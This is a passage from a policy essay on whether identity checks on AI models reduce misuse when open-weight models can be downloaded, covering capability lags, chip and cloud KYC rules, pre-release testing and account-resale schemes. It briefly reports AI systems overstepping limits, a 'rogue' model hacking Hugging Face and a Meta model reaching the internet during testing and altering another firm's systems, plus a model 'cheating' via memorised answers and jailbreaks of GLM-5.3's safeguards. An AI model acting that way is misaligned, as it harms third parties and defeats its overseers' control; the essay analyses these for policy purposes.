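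### What people gain from open weights

Many people want open-weight models precisely because they can use them without going through a company, so the lack of an identity check is not a loophole that developers forgot to close.

Privacy is the most obvious reason to run a downloaded model. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential files to anyone else. Cooley's guide lists this as a main advantage, particularly for data subject to special privacy rules, but notes that the organisation then becomes responsible for security, access controls and monitoring. An employer can still check who uses the model and keep logs, but these checks are voluntary, and a malicious user running their own copy won't carry them out.

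Researchers also benefit, because they can inspect and alter an open-weight model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with the risks, give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. Blumenthal and Hawley also accepted, in a letter otherwise very critical of Meta, that open access can help people find and fix vulnerabilities. A local copy also stays the same, as Solaiman and colleagues note, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

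People with a local copy also don't depend on the provider, so they can keep using the model if the provider suspends them by mistake, leaves their country or withdraws the model. In 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies backed a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that such models support competition and innovation, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia launches 30B open-weight AI model for agentic tasks*. The signatories have their own interests in the matter. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run the models.

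A better argument comes from an attack on Hugging Face itself. The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak Access are supposed to serve such defenders, but defenders have to apply and pass the vetting first, and an attack may not leave time for that.

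## How capable are the models that anyone can run without a check?

Anyone OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model instead. How much the refusal achieves then depends on whether that model is good enough for what the person wants to do (the fifth condition). In 2026 measurements, the best open-weight models were roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones. That makes them good enough for many cyberattacks but not the hardest ones, while there is little public evidence about how useful they are for biology.

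### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers express the gap in months by taking an open-weight model's test score, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the time between the two releases. But different researchers use quite different tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists its findings in *Open-weight models*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of the index for cybersecurity. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates the lag from a similar index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

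Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and uses a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. It reports the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

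| Test | Published | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general | May 2026 | The best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, general | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
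| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI found that the lag on cybersecurity had shrunk from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025.

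Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on eight private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data. Many public tests have also become too easy to distinguish between models. On a set of school mathematics problems, CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 99.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April. On a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

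Memorised material can inflate hacking scores too. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that code memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation doesn't necessarily bias the comparison between open and closed models, but it makes both look better at finding unknown flaws than they are.

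Other choices make open-weight models look worse. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A determined attacker would make that effort. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that good software for giving the model tools and organising its work closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus on harder bug-finding tasks.

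A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the newest closed models are. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, as high as a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. When closed models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. In April 2026, AISI observed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures cannot predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

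All these figures describe the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier (the most capable models of the day) within a year. Z.ai also published a model between these sizes, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By the formula in the previous section, it needs about 190 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which one expensive desktop computer can provide.

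### Cyberattacks: where an older model will do

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. So by June anyone could download a model with roughly the ability to do such work, although CAISI didn't repeat the Firefox search.

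Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this "patch gap". Working offline and without human help, the model built web pages that attacked six recent versions of Firefox. The pages could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 per version. The researchers could not repeat the attack on Chrome.

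Open-weight models also do well against ordinary websites and company networks. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security published a test of how well models find flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, which no closed model in the test beat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security ran the models inside its own attack software, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

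A test by the evaluation company Vals is more relevant because it included a model that OpenAI offers only through its restricted-access programme. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which retells a report in WIRED, describes two simulated break-ins. The restricted model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model. A criminal who wants to try to break into hundreds of poorly defended companies might choose DeepSeek even if OpenAI would serve him, because it is cheaper and he can run it where nobody monitors him.

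These models' refusals do little to prevent misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit step by step when the request stated no criminal purpose. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular also saw no refusals when it tested the model on 13 attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

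### Cyberattacks: where only the frontier will do

The gap is much wider for attacks on well-defended software. In ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, models receive 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and must build the most powerful exploit they can. The most serious exploits allow arbitrary code execution, meaning an attacker can run any program on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, last updated in August) reports that the strongest closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3, the largest of the open-weight models in the previous section, achieved it for none.

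GLM-5.3 has probably narrowed this gap. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, it ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models the company compared, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it failed on Chrome in Epoch AI's test, which suggests that it still struggles with hardened targets.

Kimi K3 is also less reliable than the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but each failed attempt on a real network risks alerting the defenders, and the simulation doesn't penalise that.

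AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the clearest case of a task that needs a frontier model. The task was to break into a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI reported no result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, since it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench.

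AISI had switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the network also had no human defenders and that a configuration error made the attack easier than AISI intended. Even so, a median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Of the abilities tested, this is the one an identity check is most likely to keep from a refused user, because he can't yet download a model that can do the same.

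### Biology

The evidence on biology is much weaker, and most of it is about which questions models will answer. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, which answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher who asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, but we can't tell much from that about whether the answer would have helped.

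In August 2026, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind closed models on biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI also measured a small gap in general science, with GLM-5.2 scoring 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9% on difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. But growing a dangerous virus takes materials and laboratory skill as well as correct answers, and none of these results shows how far a novice could get in practice with an open-weight model.

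Developers may be better able to limit what downloadable models know about dangerous biology than about hacking. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of such topics, but also one in which it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Leaving material out is harder for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

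### What a model adds to the alternatives

The marginal risk of giving someone a model is the harm it makes possible beyond what they could already do with other models, search engines and existing tools. A check on a closed model can prevent only that extra harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal has a 2% chance of breaking into a hospital with ordinary hacking tools, 10% with the best open-weight model and 13% with a restricted closed model. If the company that runs the closed model refuses him, he will use the open-weight model, so the refusal lowers his chance by only 3 percentage points, rather than the 11 points between the closed model and ordinary tools. If a better open-weight model then raises his chance to 13%, the refusal no longer lowers it, even though the hospital is in more danger than before.

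Developers of open-weight models can use the same reasoning to defend a release, since a model slightly better than the last one adds only a little risk. Each may be right about its own model. But if ten releases each add one percentage point to the criminal's chance of success, that chance has risen by ten points, even though no single release looked dangerous.

None of the cyber tests above directly measures marginal risk. They mostly measure what a model can do alone, and Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A beginner might gain a lot from a model that experts consider outdated, even if an expert with good tools may gain little from any of the models tested. This is a reason to doubt that checks on the newest models do much to reduce the risk from beginners.

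### Did the head start help?

Supporters of restricted access can accept that open-weight models will catch up. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar. Somebody has to find each software flaw, write a fix and release the update, and then users have to install it. If users don't install it in time, releasing it may even make things worse by opening a patch gap, a period in which attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix and exploit it on systems that haven't been updated.

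Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though that figure counts the flaws found, not those fixed. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla concluded in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively.

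The benefits went mainly to those Anthropic had chosen. Mediafax summarizes a paper on 13 large US firms with access, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms would suggest, but only about 40% more than a group of 26 large firms outside China would suggest. Since Anthropic picked the 13, even the lower figure may partly reflect how good their security teams already were.

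The head start helped least with installing the fixes, a problem Anthropic itself warned about. Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits, and Anthropic's public models could also build some once the company had switched off their safeguards. Epoch AI's October test then showed that a downloadable model could attack Firefox in this way. Mozilla was among the main beneficiaries of early access, yet six months later it was still publishing fixes before its users could install them. Mozilla could presumably shorten that gap by changing its release process, but a hospital with old equipment has fewer options. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics within a week.

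The head start was also short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested it. Anthropic considers it similar to Mythos Preview, which would make the head start about five months. Barry's figures suggest it was a little longer. If Epoch AI counted the 6–7 month lag from August, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn says the restricted programmes did a lot of good but thinks attackers can now use GLM-5.3 Flash to run automated attacks around the clock.

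Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that closed weights may buy time without changing the long-term outcome, and that restrictions can leave defenders with worse tools than their attackers. The first point is hardly an objection, since the head start is only meant to buy time. The second is stronger, and the attack on Hugging Face illustrates it. It favours identity checks over invitation-only access, because checks let more defenders use closed models in the months before open-weight models catch up.

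The months of delay help less in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software and governments need years to build up vaccines and disease surveillance.

A model can already break into AISI's hardened network. If downloadable models continue to lag by four to seven months, people will be able to download one with that ability by about the middle of 2027. After AISI published its result in December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

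## Could checks on chips, cloud computing or model releases close the gap?

People can run a downloaded model without the developer's permission, but they still need a computer, and someone must first have trained and published the model. Governments could therefore require checks when companies sell chips, rent out computing power or release models. Such checks might delay the next powerful open-weight model, but they would do little about the models people already have.

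### Renting computing power

Many AI developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which bills them by the hour. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim proposed using those bills to decide which customers to check. A provider can work out how many calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a customer has run from the chip-hours and the type of chip, without looking at the customer's data. The scheme would apply to customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

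Providers would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. They would have to establish the customer's legal name, registration and directors, and identify anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. They would also ask what the computing power was for, keep records of whom they had served or refused, and watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose. They would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those with unclear funding or requests for far more computing power than the best current models need. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. Companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations under trade restrictions, would need a government licence.

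This would catch a company that trained a very large model on rented American chips under its own name. Egan and Heim acknowledge several ways around it. A customer could split a training run into smaller jobs and spread them over several providers, much as bank customers used to split their deposits. Splitting is harder with AI because developers want thousands of closely connected chips in one place, but providers would still have to share information to notice it, which competition law might prevent. A customer could also hide behind a shell company or lie about the purpose. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is doing. And if only the United States had such rules, customers could move to providers elsewhere.

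The scheme also deliberately leaves out the everyday running of finished models. A rule of thumb shows how little computing power that takes:

FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 84 billion FLOP per token. If an attacker's software agents process a billion tokens, roughly the length of 10,000 novels, they use about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives as an example of a threshold for closer scrutiny of training runs.

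Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If it were a thousandth as high, the attacker would still use less than a hundredth of the computing power needed to reach it, while many ordinary researchers and companies would exceed it. A large firm's customer-service chatbot might well process more tokens than the attacker does. Computing power can help identify someone training a frontier model, but it is almost no help in detecting misuse of a finished one.

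### The cloud rule that the US proposed in 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have reached smaller customers. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal combined a January 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity with part of an October 2023 order on AI, as Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains.

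The reports were limited to large training runs, but the identity check was for foreign customers generally, so it could have covered a foreign criminal who rented a single server to run a downloaded model. An American doing the same would not have had to verify their identity, nor would anyone using their own computer.

The proposed rule would have given providers a year to comply once it became final, according to Mondaq (2024), but it seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the public consultation closed on 29 April 2024. A policy database's copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, collected in March 2025, also describes the rule as not finalised.

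### Selling chips, and knowing the customer's customer

The US government has since moved towards using its chip export rules to control rented computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips by the mid-2020s, but it appeared they could rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. A seller who checked only the data centre would have found a legitimate Malaysian business and missed the Chinese company renting the chips.

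In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, agreed to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to run "rigorous" KYC checks on people who use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and North Korea.

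A broader rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, because a data centre needs permission if it later starts renting them to such companies.

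The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That may hinder training a frontier model, but running Kimi K3 takes only 14 H200s by the earlier estimate. A data centre could therefore host about 50 copies for Chinese companies without reaching the limit. The rule depends on where a company and its parent are based, so it would not cover a French ransomware gang that rented one server.

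The BIS rule may not survive a legal challenge either. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. As of November, the House had passed that bill but the Senate had not, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Nvidia has told buyers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. For big data centres this is looser than the BIS rule, since a company with 2,000 H200s could rent 1,000 of them to Chinese firms and still meet Nvidia's condition.

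Other proposals would track chips after they are sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a worldwide chip registry, records of each change of owner, and location checks. Congress may soon require something similar. In early December, party leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said one is meant to tag every exported chip to show which country it goes to. Tracking could expose smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't show what model it is running or who is using it.

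Customer checks are least useful for hardware that people already own. Someone who bought a gaming PC in 2025 can run Muse Glimmer on it today. No check at the shop could have revealed this, since the model didn't exist yet and the buyer may not have planned to run one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* discusses building controls into the hardware, such as chips that need a licence to keep working or that run only approved models, but says these features aren't ready. Even if they were, older computers wouldn't have them.

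Chip controls could still help identity checks indirectly. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, their open-weight models may fall further behind the best closed ones, which would leave refused users with a worse substitute and give defenders more time. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers controls on computing power the only realistically enforceable option because chips, unlike software, are scarce and traceable. NDTV Profit reports that the US government has accused Moonshot AI, which made Kimi K3, of using Nvidia chips through data centres in other Asian countries. If that is true, the November rule targets a real way that powerful open-weight models are developed, but it can't restrict access to Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

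### Testing a model before its release

A government could instead step in before a developer publishes the weights, while it is still possible to refuse access. It could require the developer to submit the model for testing. If the model proved dangerous, the government could allow only hosted access, where identity checks work.

Anthropic supported mandatory testing in a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed a ban, arguing that it would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted to keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and test all sufficiently capable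 models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it. He thought this might be possible, at least for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

*Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign the industry letter in defence of open-weight models. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that critics of closer scrutiny, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, say it could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic competes with open-weight models, so it stands to gain from closer scrutiny of them. Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich company can pay for testing more easily than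 a small open-source team can. It thinks less capable models should be exempt, an idea Amodei welcomed, but that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone.

The firm also suggests tiered access with accountability for professionals who use local models because commercial providers refuse to help with authorised security work. The vetted programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic offer roughly that, but they can't help people whose confidential material must stay on their own machines.

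The US government has its own review for powerful new models. The White House has not published the framework, but sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models. Because the review is voluntary, an extension might not reach the Chinese developers behind most of the best ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," a lobbyist told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

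MacCarthy considers it a mistake to exclude models with published weights from review. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, got onto the internet through a testing company's error and altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from a review.

Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards before they measure what it can do. If the model still can't give serious help with an attack, its missing safeguards matter less. If it can, the developer shouldn't count on safeguards to make publication safe. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that testing such a model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models.

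In his statement, Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it, and enforce the ban through websites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argues that this would drive dangerous models underground, where they would be less attractive and harder to find. The ban could work well against an American developer that hasn't yet published its model. If the model had already been released in China, the ban would mostly affect people who depend on American websites or hosts. The LLaMA leak showed that a takedown achieves little once a file is on BitTorrent. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach companies and servers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China. He would also make passing the tests a condition of access to the American market, to give foreign developers a reason to take part.

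In 2024, the US government set out the case against restricting model weights in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a report by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. Restrictions would make it harder for outsiders to examine models and improve their safety, and might push investment and talent abroad. Some commenters argued that restrictions might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. A threshold based on size could miss serious harms, because people were making sexual images of children with models far below the 10 billion parameters the government used to define powerful ones. And if other countries didn't restrict their own models, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. This last argument has become stronger since 2024, because the best open-weight models now come from China.

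The NTIA report also discusses two less drastic options. In a staged release, the developer gradually widens access while watching for problems. Identity checks could be useful in the early stages, when users would have only hosted access that the developer could still withdraw. Alternatively, the government could monitor models for signs of unacceptable risk and prepare to respond. Monitoring preserves the benefits of openness, but a model can't be recalled if the warning comes after publication.

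### Biology: checking the scientist and the DNA order

Some AI models design proteins or predict their structure, which is useful for making medicines but might also help someone design a pathogen. Filters can't reliably separate the two uses. Software can compare a design with known pathogens, but a new design may not resemble any of them, and scientists can't yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it would be dangerous. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore proposes a three-tier approach that focuses more on the user.

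In the first tier, a researcher applies through her university, company or hospital, which confirms her identity and vouches for her project. The organisation hosting the model decides which institutions to trust, sets stricter requirements for more dangerous models, and excludes people on government sanctions lists. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the model could lose access for all its researchers. Unaffiliated scientists would need an institution to sponsor them, a problem discussed in a later section.

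In the second tier, software screens what the model produces. If a design resembles part of a virus, the host can hold it back until a person reviews it. A researcher developing a flu vaccine has a good reason to produce such designs, so she could continue. Someone who had said he was studying mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, would face more questions.

The third tier looks for patterns over time, such as repeated flagged designs or work that gradually departs from the stated project. Again, a person decides whether to suspend the user. Hosts would also share lists of banned users so that those users couldn't simply switch to another host.

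The proposal fits the problem better than a passport check does, because a university knows whether someone works in its laboratory and what she works on. But it depends on hosted access, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that open models bypass it entirely. They write that biological AI tools "must not be made open source" if it is to apply, and suggest that the government use research funding or export controls to keep the most capable ones hosted. That would come too late for tools such as RFdiffusion, a protein design model they give as an example, which is already available to download. They also acknowledge that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people, and that monitoring may not detect a genuine scientist who misuses the model slowly and carefully.

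A check on DNA orders has an advantage over these measures because it applies whether a design came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. A protein or virus designed on a computer can't harm anyone until somebody makes it, and many laboratories order the DNA they need from specialised companies. Under US guidance from 2024, these companies should compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. The customer check becomes more valuable as AI improves, because a new design may get past the database comparison, but the company can still ask why someone without a laboratory wants it.

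DNA checks have gaps too. Feldman and colleagues point out that people could order from companies abroad, and that some laboratories have their own machines for making short pieces of DNA. A malicious scientist at a real laboratory might pass the customer check. Still, someone who wants to misuse a downloaded biology model has to obtain physical materials, which a supplier can refuse to sell. Hacking has no such step, because an exploit is ready to use as soon as a local model writes it.

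## How do people who would fail a check get access anyway?

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, but many Chinese programmers use it. Some rent an account that a person in another country opened for them. Others use a relay, a server abroad that pools many accounts and forwards their requests, so that Anthropic sees the relay and not the user. Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic can refuse anyone it recognises as ineligible. The checks fail here on the second and third of the five conditions, which require that the identity be real and that the person who passed the check be the one using the model.

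Most of the buyers that researchers and journalists describe want a better tool for their work. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab lists professors, students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) describes academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. But Qian warns that a terrorist could plausibly use the methods these buyers use to reach a frontier model without being traceable.

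### Renting an identity

In November 2026, HK01's *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業* reported that account sellers were looking for real people to take Anthropic's ID check because invented identities had become harder to get through. One team advertised a 1,500 km motorcycle trip from Bali to Sumatra to find village women who would take the check for cash. HK01 noted that the team's photos didn't prove anyone had completed a deal. In the newsletter ChinaTalk in December, the journalist Francis Cheng matched some of the team's images to places in Java and Sumatra, so the trip appears to have been real.

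Cheng also interviewed Indonesians who had done such work. A 24-year-old woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for opening a Claude account and buying a subscription with an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. She estimated that this was 3% of her monthly income. A university student recruited about 20 others. Each finished job paid about $3, with 30,000 rupiah going to the recruit and 20,000 to the student. A face check came up on some devices, and the job ended if the recruit failed it. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

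A recruit in Indonesia, where Anthropic offers its service, passes every part of the check honestly by showing her own identity card and taking a live selfie. She then hands over the account to someone in Shenzhen, who types the prompts. More accurate document and face tests wouldn't prevent this, because she hasn't forged anything.

To catch the account's buyer, Anthropic would have to notice a change in the account's use after enrolment, or ask for another selfie from time to time. Repeat selfies would force the seller to find the same woman each time, but honest users would have to repeat the check too. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* (2026) recommends passkeys against automated mass sign-ups. These are the kind of login secret that OpenAI's hardware keys hold. Okta, which sells login systems, had not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracked. But it accepts that they won't stop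 a determined human from creating an account, so they wouldn't stop a recruit working for a fee.

Brokers could build on an existing trade. Cryptocurrency exchanges have run similar checks for years, and Cheng traces the sale of identities for them back to at least 2019, when an investor in Beijing paid 600 yuan (about $90) for somebody's documents. By 2024 recruiters were offering Indonesians less than $2 to verify an exchange account. Cheng calculates a drop of about 98%, but this compares what a buyer paid with what a recruit received, so it may reflect the middlemen's share more than falling prices. One broker who moved from crypto accounts to Claude accounts told Cheng that mostly the same people overseas did the work.

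A similar trade exists in Russia, another country Anthropic doesn't serve. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports that middlemen charge 4,000–5,000 roubles per check and recruit people from Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites to lend their documents. The article relies on a Telegram news channel.

### Why bans leave the trade standing

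Qian describes a supply chain in which most participants never deal with each other directly. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk. They depend on other specialists for foreign phone numbers, payment cards and, where necessary, people who will pass an ID check. Relay operators put the accounts into a pool, spread customers' requests across it and replace accounts as they fail. Resellers buy access wholesale from relay operators and sell it to individuals. The final customers include companies that build Claude into their own products.

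Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so a ban removes only one piece of it. If a relay has 100 accounts and Anthropic bans ten, the operator moves their users to the other 90 and orders ten more. If Anthropic shuts out the relay entirely, the account merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers can sign up with another relay. Qian estimates that a new relay can be running within hours. Relays without official registration are illegal in China, but Qian reports that most small ones go unpunished.

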